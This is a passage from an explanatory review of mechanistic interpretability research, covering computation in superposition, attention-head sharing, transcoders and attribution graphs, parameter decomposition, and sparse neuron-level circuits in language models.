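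Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, extended the idea from ANDs, which are very simple circuits, to whole small networks. They concluded that how many of these fit into a large network depends on their total number of weights, not neurons. Some of the mathematics was wrong because it underestimated how errors build up over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected it with a slightly different construction.

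The corrected version embeds T small networks, each with d neurons per layer, in a large network with m neurons per layer, where m is smaller than Td. It assigns each neuron of a small network to S neurons in the large one. These S neurons all receive the input the original neuron would have received, and the next layer averages their outputs, which protects against noise. Two neurons from the same small network never share a neuron in the large network, and two from different small networks share at most one.

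Linsefors and Bushnaq make four assumptions:

- The number of small networks active on any input, k, is much smaller than m/d.
- Small errors do not switch an inactive network on.
- All the neurons of an inactive network output zero.
- The weights of different small networks are uncorrelated.

They say that something similar would work without the last two, but the construction would be more complicated.

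The noise starts with active networks leaking into inactive ones through shared neurons. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive networks process the leaked signals, and part of the result lands on neurons that active networks use. Switching a small network off does not remove its weights, so all T networks can contribute to this noise. The ReLU keeps it under control. Neurons that serve only inactive networks stay at zero as long as the noise is small, so noise can pass only through neurons that an active network is using. From the second layer onwards, the typical error in an active network is about

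√((l − 1)kT) · d/m

in layer l, leaving constants aside.

Suppose the large network has 10,000 neurons per layer and each small network has 10. If each small network had its own neurons, 1,000 would fit. If we embed 5,000 instead, with two active at a time, the typical error is about 0.1 in the second layer and 0.2 in the fifth, relative to a signal of size 1. If the ReLU didn't reduce the error, it would more than double in every layer and overwhelm the signal by about the fifth. If S is 5, each small network uses 50 of the 10,000 neurons in a layer, and about 25 small networks share each neuron. Removing one neuron would therefore slightly weaken about 25 unrelated circuits.

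The noise stays below the signal on every input only if T is at most about m²/(k²d²), ignoring logarithms. The small networks together then have fewer weights than the large one, which agrees with Adler and Shavit's result. But the large network must be very wide. If we accept a typical error of 0.1 in the second layer, m/d must be above 100k for superposition to fit in more small networks than separate neurons would, which is hard to reach in a small experiment. The hand-coded network in *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) has a similar problem. It used S = 6, and with its method of assigning neurons, a larger S would have made some circuits overlap in more than one neuron.

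In Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, the small networks have as many layers as the large one. They say the results also extend to networks with a residual stream, though with a different embedding. A small network could presumably skip layers in such a network, because whatever it writes to the stream stays available.

Linsefors and Bushnaq also predict that each circuit will use only a small fraction of the neurons in a layer, because any neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. If they are right, circuits in real networks could be sparse and still use many more neurons than each would need in a network of its own.

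### When several heads share a pattern of attention

These constructions are for MLP blocks, but attention heads could share work too. In attention-head superposition, several heads together produce a pattern of attention that none of them has alone, and each head takes part in several such patterns.

Suppose a model has to copy information from the previous word. Head A attends equally to the previous word and to the first word of the text, while head B attends only to the first word. If both copy the same kind of information, and the model adds twice A's output and subtracts B's, we get

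2(½ previous + ½ first) − first = previous.

Together, the two heads act like a single head that attends only to the previous word. If we remove B, the output also contains the first word, even though B never attended to the previous word. If we remove A, only B's negative contribution remains, so B appears to work against the task.

A model can also handle more patterns than it has heads if it rarely needs several at once. For example, suppose head A responds in situations 1 and 2, head B responds in situations 2 and 3, and each otherwise outputs nothing. Then A alone indicates situation 1, B alone indicates situation 3, and both together indicate situation 2. This code fails if situations 1 and 3 occur together, because the model cannot distinguish that from situation 2.

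The three Name Mover Heads of the IOI circuit could be an example of shared attention, but they could also be three ordinary copies. Similar behavior isn't enough to tell which. We would also need to know whether each head takes part in other patterns, and whether the heads' outputs make sense only when added together. The noise calculations above don't carry over directly to attention. Linsefors and Bushnaq say they have not investigated whether the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, helps reduce noise.

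### A toy model that seemed to compute in superposition

These results show what well-chosen weights could do, but training may find other solutions. The best-known test of this is a toy model called compressed computation, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 to evaluate parameter decomposition. It has 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1, and has to output x + ReLU(x) for each one. A residual connection supplies the x, but the model has only 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLUs. A network that computed 50 ReLUs perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 1/12, or 0.083, per active input. The trained network had a lower error, and its weights involved all 100 inputs, which looked like computation in superposition.

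Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. The model first places its inputs along random, nearly orthogonal directions in 1,000 dimensions. When the residual connection carries them to the output, each output also picks up a little of the other inputs. The neurons can reduce the error by cancelling this mixture, without computing any extra ReLUs. Mathematically, the task is the same as training the neurons to produce

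ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M mixes the inputs.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained networks with different versions of M. The advantage on sparse inputs disappeared when they set M to zero, but came back when they used a random matrix, and it grew with the size of the matrix up to a point. When they took a network trained with the mixture and continued training it without the mixture, the error immediately returned to that of a network that ignores half the functions. So the mixture had not merely helped training find a good solution for the ReLUs. They could not fully explain how the trained network works, but its low error is no longer evidence of computation in superposition.

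Heimersheim, one of the researchers behind this analysis, later found a version that does seem to work. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the network had to output only ReLU(x), and trained it on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, which penalizes large errors much more. For example, 50 errors of size 1 and 100 errors of size 0.7 have almost the same total square, 50 and 49, but their fourth powers total 50 and 24. Under this loss, the network therefore does much better by making moderate errors on every function than by ignoring half of them.

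With squared error, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half. Each input activated between five and seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responded to between ten and twelve inputs. To check that the choice of neurons identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activation values to the neurons of another. In every case they tried, the output switched to the one for the second input.

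They then replaced the trained weights with a much simpler design. It keeps the list of neurons for each input but has only three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons on the list, one for all the others, and a scale for the output. Apart from that scale, the output weights are set to undo the input weights as well as possible. The design's loss was only 1.13 times the trained network's, and a design with lists made by hand did equally well. These results are much stronger evidence than a low loss alone, because they show how the network shares its neurons.

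Training can therefore produce computation in superposition, but the result depends heavily on the loss. Every power above two that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried gave the same kind of solution. Language models train on a different loss, which depends on the probability they give to the correct next token, so we can't tell from the toy model what they learn.

### Sparse and dense solutions

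In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on universal-AND, usually with 1,000 neurons and 100 features, three of them active at a time. The networks solved the task differently from how Hänni and colleagues had proposed. Every neuron had a sizeable weight for every feature and contributed to every AND.

The weights of each neuron took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups, depending on which weight each feature has. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active features, their outputs are:

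| Active features | Both weights 0.1 | Only the first 0.1 | Only the second 0.1 | Both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the two outer columns, subtract the two inner ones and multiply by four, we get 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active features add noise, which the network reduces by averaging over many neurons in each group. Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise falls in proportion to 1/m, compared with only about 1/√m for the sparse construction. Using every neuron is therefore more accurate when few features are active.

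Newgas also gave the network enough neurons for each of the 4,950 pairs to have its own, but the network still spread every AND across all its neurons. A shortage of neurons therefore can't be the only reason computations spread out. The training also penalised large weights, which favours many small contributions over a few large ones. When ten or more features were active, the networks began to find worse solutions, some of which just added the two features.

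These results seem to contradict Linsefors and Bushnaq's prediction that circuits use few neurons. But Newgas's network had noise-free inputs, only one layer of neurons, and no limit on the number of weights that read off the answers. Linsefors reports preliminary experiments in which one-layer networks also formed dense circuits, but switched to sparse ones when their inputs contained noise like that from an earlier layer. If this result holds, Newgas's dense solution may not carry over to deep networks.

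### Memorising names without superposition

A network may also need fewer neurons than expected because it uses a shortcut. Suppose a network has to recognise eight famous athletes and reject mismatched names, such as "Peyton Ruth". One handcrafted solution uses six neurons, each covering four athletes and responding only when it receives both a first name and a last name from its group. Three neurons cover each athlete, so "Peyton Manning" activates three, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only two. The network accepts a name if more than 2.5 neurons respond. With 64 athletes, 12 neurons are enough. This is computation in superposition, since each neuron helps to recognise many people.

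Researchers then trained a six-neuron network on the same eight names. A couple of its neurons worked like the handcrafted ones, but others formed pairs that used subtraction. In its simplest form, this method gives each first name a different number and the matching last name its negative. "Babe" might get +1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" gets +2 and "Manning" −2. Only correct names add up to zero. One neuron detects positive totals and another negative ones, so two neurons can check any number of names, as long as no first or last name appears twice. The researchers also got networks with only two neurons to learn this, though this often required special starting weights or training schedules.

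The subtraction method puts all the names on one line and checks for zero, without superposing anything. So a network that stores more facts than it has neurons isn't necessarily computing in superposition. But the method shows only whether the name is correct, not whose name it is. A network that also had to output the athlete's sport would need to store the athlete's identity, so the handcrafted method might suit it better.

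### Signs of error correction in language models

Nobody has yet reverse-engineered computation in superposition in a language model as fully as in the toy model of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim. The evidence that language models compute this way is indirect. If a deep network computes in superposition, it has to remove noise between layers, so small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment that found this effect in GPT-2 small, but they call it weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions a later study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which reports that large language models correct errors in specific features. The theory predicts this error correction, but resisting noise could also benefit a network in which each function had its own neurons.

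## Looking for small circuits in features and parameter components

If circuits look large only because superposition spreads features over many neurons, they should look small when researchers describe them using better units than neurons. Most researchers find such units by learning features from the network's activations, then trace how these features affect one another. A newer approach splits the network's weights into components instead.

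### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that researchers use for dictionary learning, has two layers. Its encoder computes a strength f_i(x) for each direction in the dictionary by taking a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector x and replacing negative results with zero. Its decoder adds up the directions d_i in those proportions, plus a constant, to produce an approximation x′. Training minimises the average of

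L = |x − x′|² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)|d_i|.

The first term penalises errors, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the factor |d_i|, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, these autoencoders used fewer than 300 of their millions of directions, and they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

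This lists the features present at one point in the network but does not show how the network computed them. An MLP block lies between one layer's features and the next, so one feature affects another through many neurons that also respond to everything else in the input. The link between the two features therefore has no fixed strength. Sharkey and colleagues object more generally that feature directions describe what goes into and comes out of a network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves.

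A transcoder avoids the first problem by replacing the MLP block. It is built like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the block's output from the block's input. Each of its units reads one direction from the residual stream and, if active, writes another direction back. Researchers call these units features, although they may not match the features the model uses. The strength of the direct link between two transcoder features is the dot product of the direction the earlier one writes and the direction the later one reads, so it is the same for every input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used these links to trace circuits backwards. The method starts from one feature, calculates how much each earlier feature and attention head contributed to it, and then does the same for the contributors.

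### Features that build up over several layers

A network may compute a feature over several layers. Suppose three consecutive MLP blocks each add a third of the signal for "Copenhagen". With a separate transcoder for each block, we get three nearly identical features, linked by steps that only strengthen the signal. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The path also ends early if one of the transcoders misses the feature.

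They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the stream at one layer but can contribute to the output of the MLP block at that layer and at every later one. The predicted output of the block at layer l is

y′_l = Σ_{k≤l} D_{k→l} a_k,

where a_k lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and D_{k→l} contains the directions they write at layer l. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a penalty on active features. This penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it comes close to counting how many are active.

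On the Copenhagen prompt, separate transcoders gave a chain in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthened each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with features in layer 1. If the original model also strengthens these features over several layers, the cross-layer version leaves that out. In a pair of example graphs for one analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these shorter paths increase the risk of describing a different computation from the model's own.

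### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Substituting a model's transcoder for all its MLP blocks gives a replacement model. With ten million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since they left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining it.

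To close the gap, they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP block's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the rescaling steps at their values from the original run. The result matches the original model's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that this holds only on that prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input.

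The only non-linear steps left are the thresholds of the features themselves. The contribution of feature s to feature t is then

A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t},

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_{s→t} adds up every direct route from s to t through the stream and the frozen attention heads. These contributions account for the whole input of t. For example, if its incoming edges are 3, 1 and −2, its input before the threshold is 2. An attribution graph shows these edges between the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate next tokens.

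Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. They estimate how much each node influences the answer through every direct and indirect path, and delete the least influential nodes. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand, and the published diagrams show these groups.

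Other researchers have drawn similar graphs for models that handle images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for Gemma-3-4b-it, and *DifFRACT* (2026) did it for an image generator. Each graph in *DifFRACT* covers even less than one prompt, because it explains one feature at one position and one step of image generation.

### Two routes to 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their examples is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which the model completes with "95". The graph has an approximate route and an exact route for the last digit:

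| Step | Approximate route | Last-digit route |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combining the numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describing the sum | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" pick out 95.

Ameisen and colleagues show why a network needs something like the middle row. A feature's input is the sum of one amount that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. However, its inputs for the first two problems must add up to the same total as its inputs for the other two, because both pairs use the same first numbers and the same second numbers. If both correct problems push the feature above its threshold,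 at least one of the wrong problems must do so too. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that detects particular combinations of numbers.

They checked the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route collapsed, but the approximate route stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 we would expect from 6 + 6, so the account is not exact.

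Each of the two routes in this graph supplies information that the other lacks, so they are not copies. Another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples comes closer to redundancy. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by going from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but the graph also contains a shortcut that skips Texas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step route affects the answer despite the shortcut.

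Some of the features in the addition graph are also active outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses the same small part of a computation in quite different texts.

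A single circuit that covers every prompt is much harder to draw. The direct links between transcoder features are the same for all inputs, but many of the strongest links connect features that are never active together. These links are a form of interference and don't affect the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues got a readable graph by including only features that were active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems. For most other behaviours, they found the general connections difficult to understand.

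### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their published examples come from these successful cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often small circuits exist.

Many of the failures involve attention. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word after the earlier "Aunt". The graph takes the attention pattern as given, so it shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the head attended to it. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though an explanation may depend on why a feature stayed off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress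 features for "can't answer".

Errors in the transcoder cause other failures. An error term has no incoming edges, so a circuit can't be traced back past one. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms. Large errors are a problem for dictionaries in general. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million directions. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. They also cite work showing that these errors are partly predictable from the activations, so the dictionaries may be missing structure rather than just noise.

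A replacement model can also predict activations accurately while computing them differently from the original model. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the two models diverged further with each layer. The sizes of the effects diverged more for larger dictionaries. In a separate, more encouraging test, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Some agreement in these experiments is automatic, because the interventions hold parts of the model fixed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output, such as "Sacramento" or "98".

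Even with a perfect replacement model, the features might be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts. Features also tended to become more specific as the transcoder got larger, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, leaving, for instance, a feature for all American cities except New York and Los Angeles.

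Feature splitting can make shared circuits hard to find. If a model has one mechanism for "during" but the transcoder divides it into ten features, two prompts can appear to use different circuits when they use the same one. Grouping the features by hand hides this problem, but the groups then depend on the researcher's judgement.

The list of features also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. Retraining on the same data can also produce a different list, because training starts from random weights and several lists may fit equally well. For example, if a dictionary uses 20 directions to cover a circle representing the months, shifting them all slightly along the circle may work just as well. A feature that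 appears in only one of two dictionaries trained on the same data is unlikely to be a basic unit of the model.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights, so it does not need a replacement model with a different structure. The most recent version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, who write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

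W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ.

Each term U_cV_cᵀ has rank one, so it reads the input along one direction, V_c, and writes the result along one direction, U_c. The leftover Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more of these terms than it has rows or columns, so they can represent mechanisms in superposition. Several terms may form one larger parameter component, but Bushnaq and colleagues could usually interpret the terms individually.

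There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method imposes four demands:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Any set of parts that includes the needed ones produces nearly the same output as the whole network.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

A separate neural network predicts how much the model needs each part at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each part by a number between this score and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A part with a score of 1 therefore stays as it is, while a part with a score of 0 can be scaled to anything from zero to full strength. Even a rank-one part can sometimes be the sum of two unrelated mechanisms that are never active together, so the method also penalises parts that the model needs often.

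The third demand is stricter than the usual test of a circuit, in which everything outside the circuit is removed at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so neither would count as part of the circuit under the usual test. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both count under the stricter test.

There are too many combinations to test them all, so only some can be tested. The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, was difficult to scale up. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, tested random combinations, which can miss serious problems. Suppose the method labels 100 parts as unneeded, although 50 of them each add 0.1 to a logit and the other 50 each subtract 0.1. Multiplying each part by a random number between 0 and 1 typically changes the logit by only about 0.3, because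 most of the effects cancel out, but removing just the 50 that add 0.1 lowers it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also search for the combinations that do the most damage and train the decomposition to withstand them, which they call adversarial parameter decomposition.

The third demand should also prevent feature splitting. A transcoder can divide a general feature into many specific ones and activate only one at a time. If a parameter decomposition were split this way, the specific parts labelled as unneeded could come back on at any strength. Their outputs would add to the needed part's output and make the total too large, so the split would fail the test.

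But the four demands do not require the method to reveal redundancy. If either of two parts is enough to produce an output, the method only has to mark one as needed, because the other can then vary freely. A short list of needed parts could therefore leave out a spare mechanism.

### Results from a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices (not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back) into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each token.

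This list is short, but using only those parts makes the model noticeably worse. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also fails under stronger attacks. KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the predictions differ from the original model's, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but the third demand still holds only approximately.

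They also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks. For a given number of active components or features, their decomposition increased the loss less than the transcoders did, by all three ways of counting. However, they had trained the decomposition to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce individual layers. When they trained both on the same objectives, the advantage disappeared, although the decomposition did better on objectives it had not been trained on.

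The results on feature splitting are more convincing. Decompositions trained with half, one, two and four times the original number of parts all used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, by a slightly different count from the one above. For transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The method therefore seems to settle on a certain number of parts, whereas a transcoder with a larger dictionary splits its features further.

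The biggest weakness of this evidence is that the model is small. Researchers have used transcoder graphs to learn something about a commercial model, while parameter decomposition has so far worked on a four-layer model. We don't yet know whether the parts it finds would be as few and as interpretable in a much more capable model.

### One behaviour in several heads

Parameter decomposition also works on attention layers, which attribution graphs do not explain. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the parts usually had weights in several heads in the layers they studied. This alone is weak evidence that the heads share work, since a part can have weights in a head without doing anything useful there. They therefore examined a few behaviours of the second layer in detail.

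One of these is attention to the previous token. Many language models have a head that specialises in this. Here, one head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend to it.

How strongly a head attends from one token to another depends on a query, which it computes from the current token, and a key, which it computes from the earlier one. Bushnaq and colleagues split the matrices for both into parts, so each attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

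score = Σ (activation of query part) × (match between the parts at this distance) × (activation of key part).

One pair stood out, with a query part needed on 96.7% of tokens and a key part needed on 99.8%. The two matched most strongly at short distances, both in the specialised head and in others. When the researchers ablated the query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Ablating any other query part had no distinguishable effect. The behaviour therefore depends on a single pair of parts, although it appears to come from one head plus some weaker copies.

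The heads do not seem to be copies, though. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the heads overlapped in the directions they read from the tokens they attend to, and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less. This weakly suggests that the heads attend to the same token but read different information from it. Removing one head might then lose information that the others do not carry, even though their attention patterns are similar.

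The same query part also pairs with a key part that responds to punctuation and line breaks, which makes most of the heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. A head can therefore contribute to several behaviours and share a behaviour with other heads. Bushnaq and colleagues do not automatically call this attention-head superposition, because that also requires the layer to perform more computations than there are heads sharing them.

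Other behaviours are less spread out. A query part for verbs such as "is" and "seems" has most of its weight in one head and some in a second. It pairs with a key part for "it" and with another that responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both pairs can detect phrases such as "it is", and they move similar but not identical information, so even these smaller units do some of the same work.

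## The case that small circuits exist in ordinary neurons

Transcoders and parameter decomposition are both based on the belief that ordinary neurons are poor units of analysis. In 2026, several groups challenged this belief. They argued that circuits made of neurons had looked large mainly because earlier methods were bad at picking out the neurons that matter, and that many neurons have a fairly clear function. If they are right, researchers can study the network's own neurons without training a second network or dealing with its errors.

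### Better scores for neurons

Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 458,752 neurons, too many to ablate one by one on every input. Researchers therefore make a rough estimate of each neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes with small changes in that activation. One backward pass, a calculation that runs from the output back to the input, gives the gradients of all neurons at once.

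These estimates can be badly wrong where the network is not linear. Llama's neurons use the SiLU function, which multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the curve is at its lowest point, so the gradient is zero. The estimates therefore miss any effect that earlier parts of the network have through this value. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, moves the activation in steps from its value on another input to its value on this one, and averages the gradients over these steps. This takes one backward pass per step, and the result can still be noisy in deep networks.

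Relevance patching, or RelP, changes the backward pass instead. It freezes σ(x) at its current value, 0.22 in this example, and treats SiLU as multiplication by that number. The contribution of x is then −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is SiLU's whole output. RelP also freezes the attention patterns and the denominators of the rescaling steps, as attribution graphs do.

Finally, RelP halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two values. If the values are 2 and 3, ordinary gradients credit each with the full product of 6, so the credits add up to 12. Halving the gradients gives each value a credit of 3, for the correct total of 6. RelP needs only one backward pass and does not change the model's output.

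### Subject-verb agreement with 200 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used RelP to compare circuits of neurons with circuits of sparse autoencoder features. (This is not the Arora who studied word vectors.) In their main task, Llama 3.1 8B must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "have" rather than "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

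They measured how far the logit of the right verb leads that of the wrong one, and defined the faithfulness of a circuit as

(lead with only the circuit − lead with no nodes) / (lead of the full model − lead with no nodes).

Here "no nodes" means they mean-ablated every unit of the kind under study. If the lead is 4 in the full model, 0 with no nodes and 3.6 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 90%. They also calculated this ratio after removing just the circuit, which should give zero if the circuit contains everything the model uses.

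Much of the improvement came from Arora and colleagues' use of the activations of individual neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. Each neuron writes to many of these entries, so each entry mixes many neurons. Switching to neuron activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients they were still somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits, but RelP removed the difference. About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures.

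This shows that neurons can do as well as one published set of sparse autoencoders. It doesn't show that neurons are the best possible units, especially given the known problems with autoencoders. The attention heads also stayed active, because only neurons counted as nodes. Although the circuit contains few neurons, it needs many connections. When Arora and colleagues selected connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

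They also traced how the chat version of the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using RelP, they identified 257 neurons and chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the earlier account, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

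Changing the strength of one neuron in the group for saying a capital could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions about state capitals. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent role in a chain of reasoning.

The neurons' descriptions don't always match their groups, however. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying "Austin" promotes words ending in "un". The researchers chose these 23 neurons because they had meaningful descriptions, so we can't judge from them how interpretable the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

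### Eighteen neurons and one head

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller agreement circuit in pythia-1b, an older open model with 131,072 neurons. Eighteen neurons and one attention head capture the model's main route for agreement. The head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb, and this information lies along a single direction. The researchers found the circuit using sentences like "The key to the cabinet is", but it also worked on other kinds of sentences and on text from Wikipedia.

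Their sufficiency test is easier to pass than the one for the IOI circuit. They run the model on "The key to the cabinet", replace the circuit's activations with those from "The keys to the cabinet", and measure how far the model's preference moves from "is" to "are". The rest of the network runs normally, so the circuit has to control the choice between the two verbs but doesn't have to produce a verb on its own. This makes it hard to compare the 18 neurons with the 200 in Llama.

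Yao and colleagues also followed the circuit through training. Pythia-1b learned agreement within the first 2% of its training steps, using many more neurons than it later needed. The circuit then shrank while the model's accuracy stayed roughly the same, and a third head came to carry the number instead of the original two. The circuit mostly shrank in the same way in ten versions of a smaller model trained from different random starting points. A circuit may therefore look distributed in one model because training has not yet concentrated it.

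### Addition neurons

Agreement requires only a choice between two forms, but addition is more demanding because the answer depends on two numbers that can take many values. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a result by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that perform addition in base 10. The model uses them for plain sums and for questions about hours, months and weekdays.

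Feucht and colleagues found these neurons by first learning which parts of the activation space control the answer, then selecting the neurons whose output weights line up with those parts. The neurons form groups that respond to numbers with different periods. A neuron with a period of 10, for example, would respond in the same way to 7, 17 and 27, so its response would depend on the last digit. For the month six months after August, base-10 addition gives 8 + 6 = 14, which the model must then turn into February.

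If each human category of task had its own circuit, we wouldn't expect months and plain numbers to share neurons. The sharing seems to be partial, though. Shilov and colleagues checked their method against a separate list of neurons for each task: 28 for plain sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays.

### The argument that neurons are "already clean"

The findings so far concern a handful of tasks. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, made a much broader claim in "Neural networks are already clean", an October 2026 essay for the AI company Goodfire. He argued that most neurons have one main meaning and that researchers had misread the evidence for polysemantic neurons.

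Cammarata's best-known example comes from the vision model InceptionV1, in which one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that the network had packed unrelated features together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which both kinds of image contain. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activity in the opposite direction. An explanation invented only to connect cats with cars would probably not cover these additional cases.

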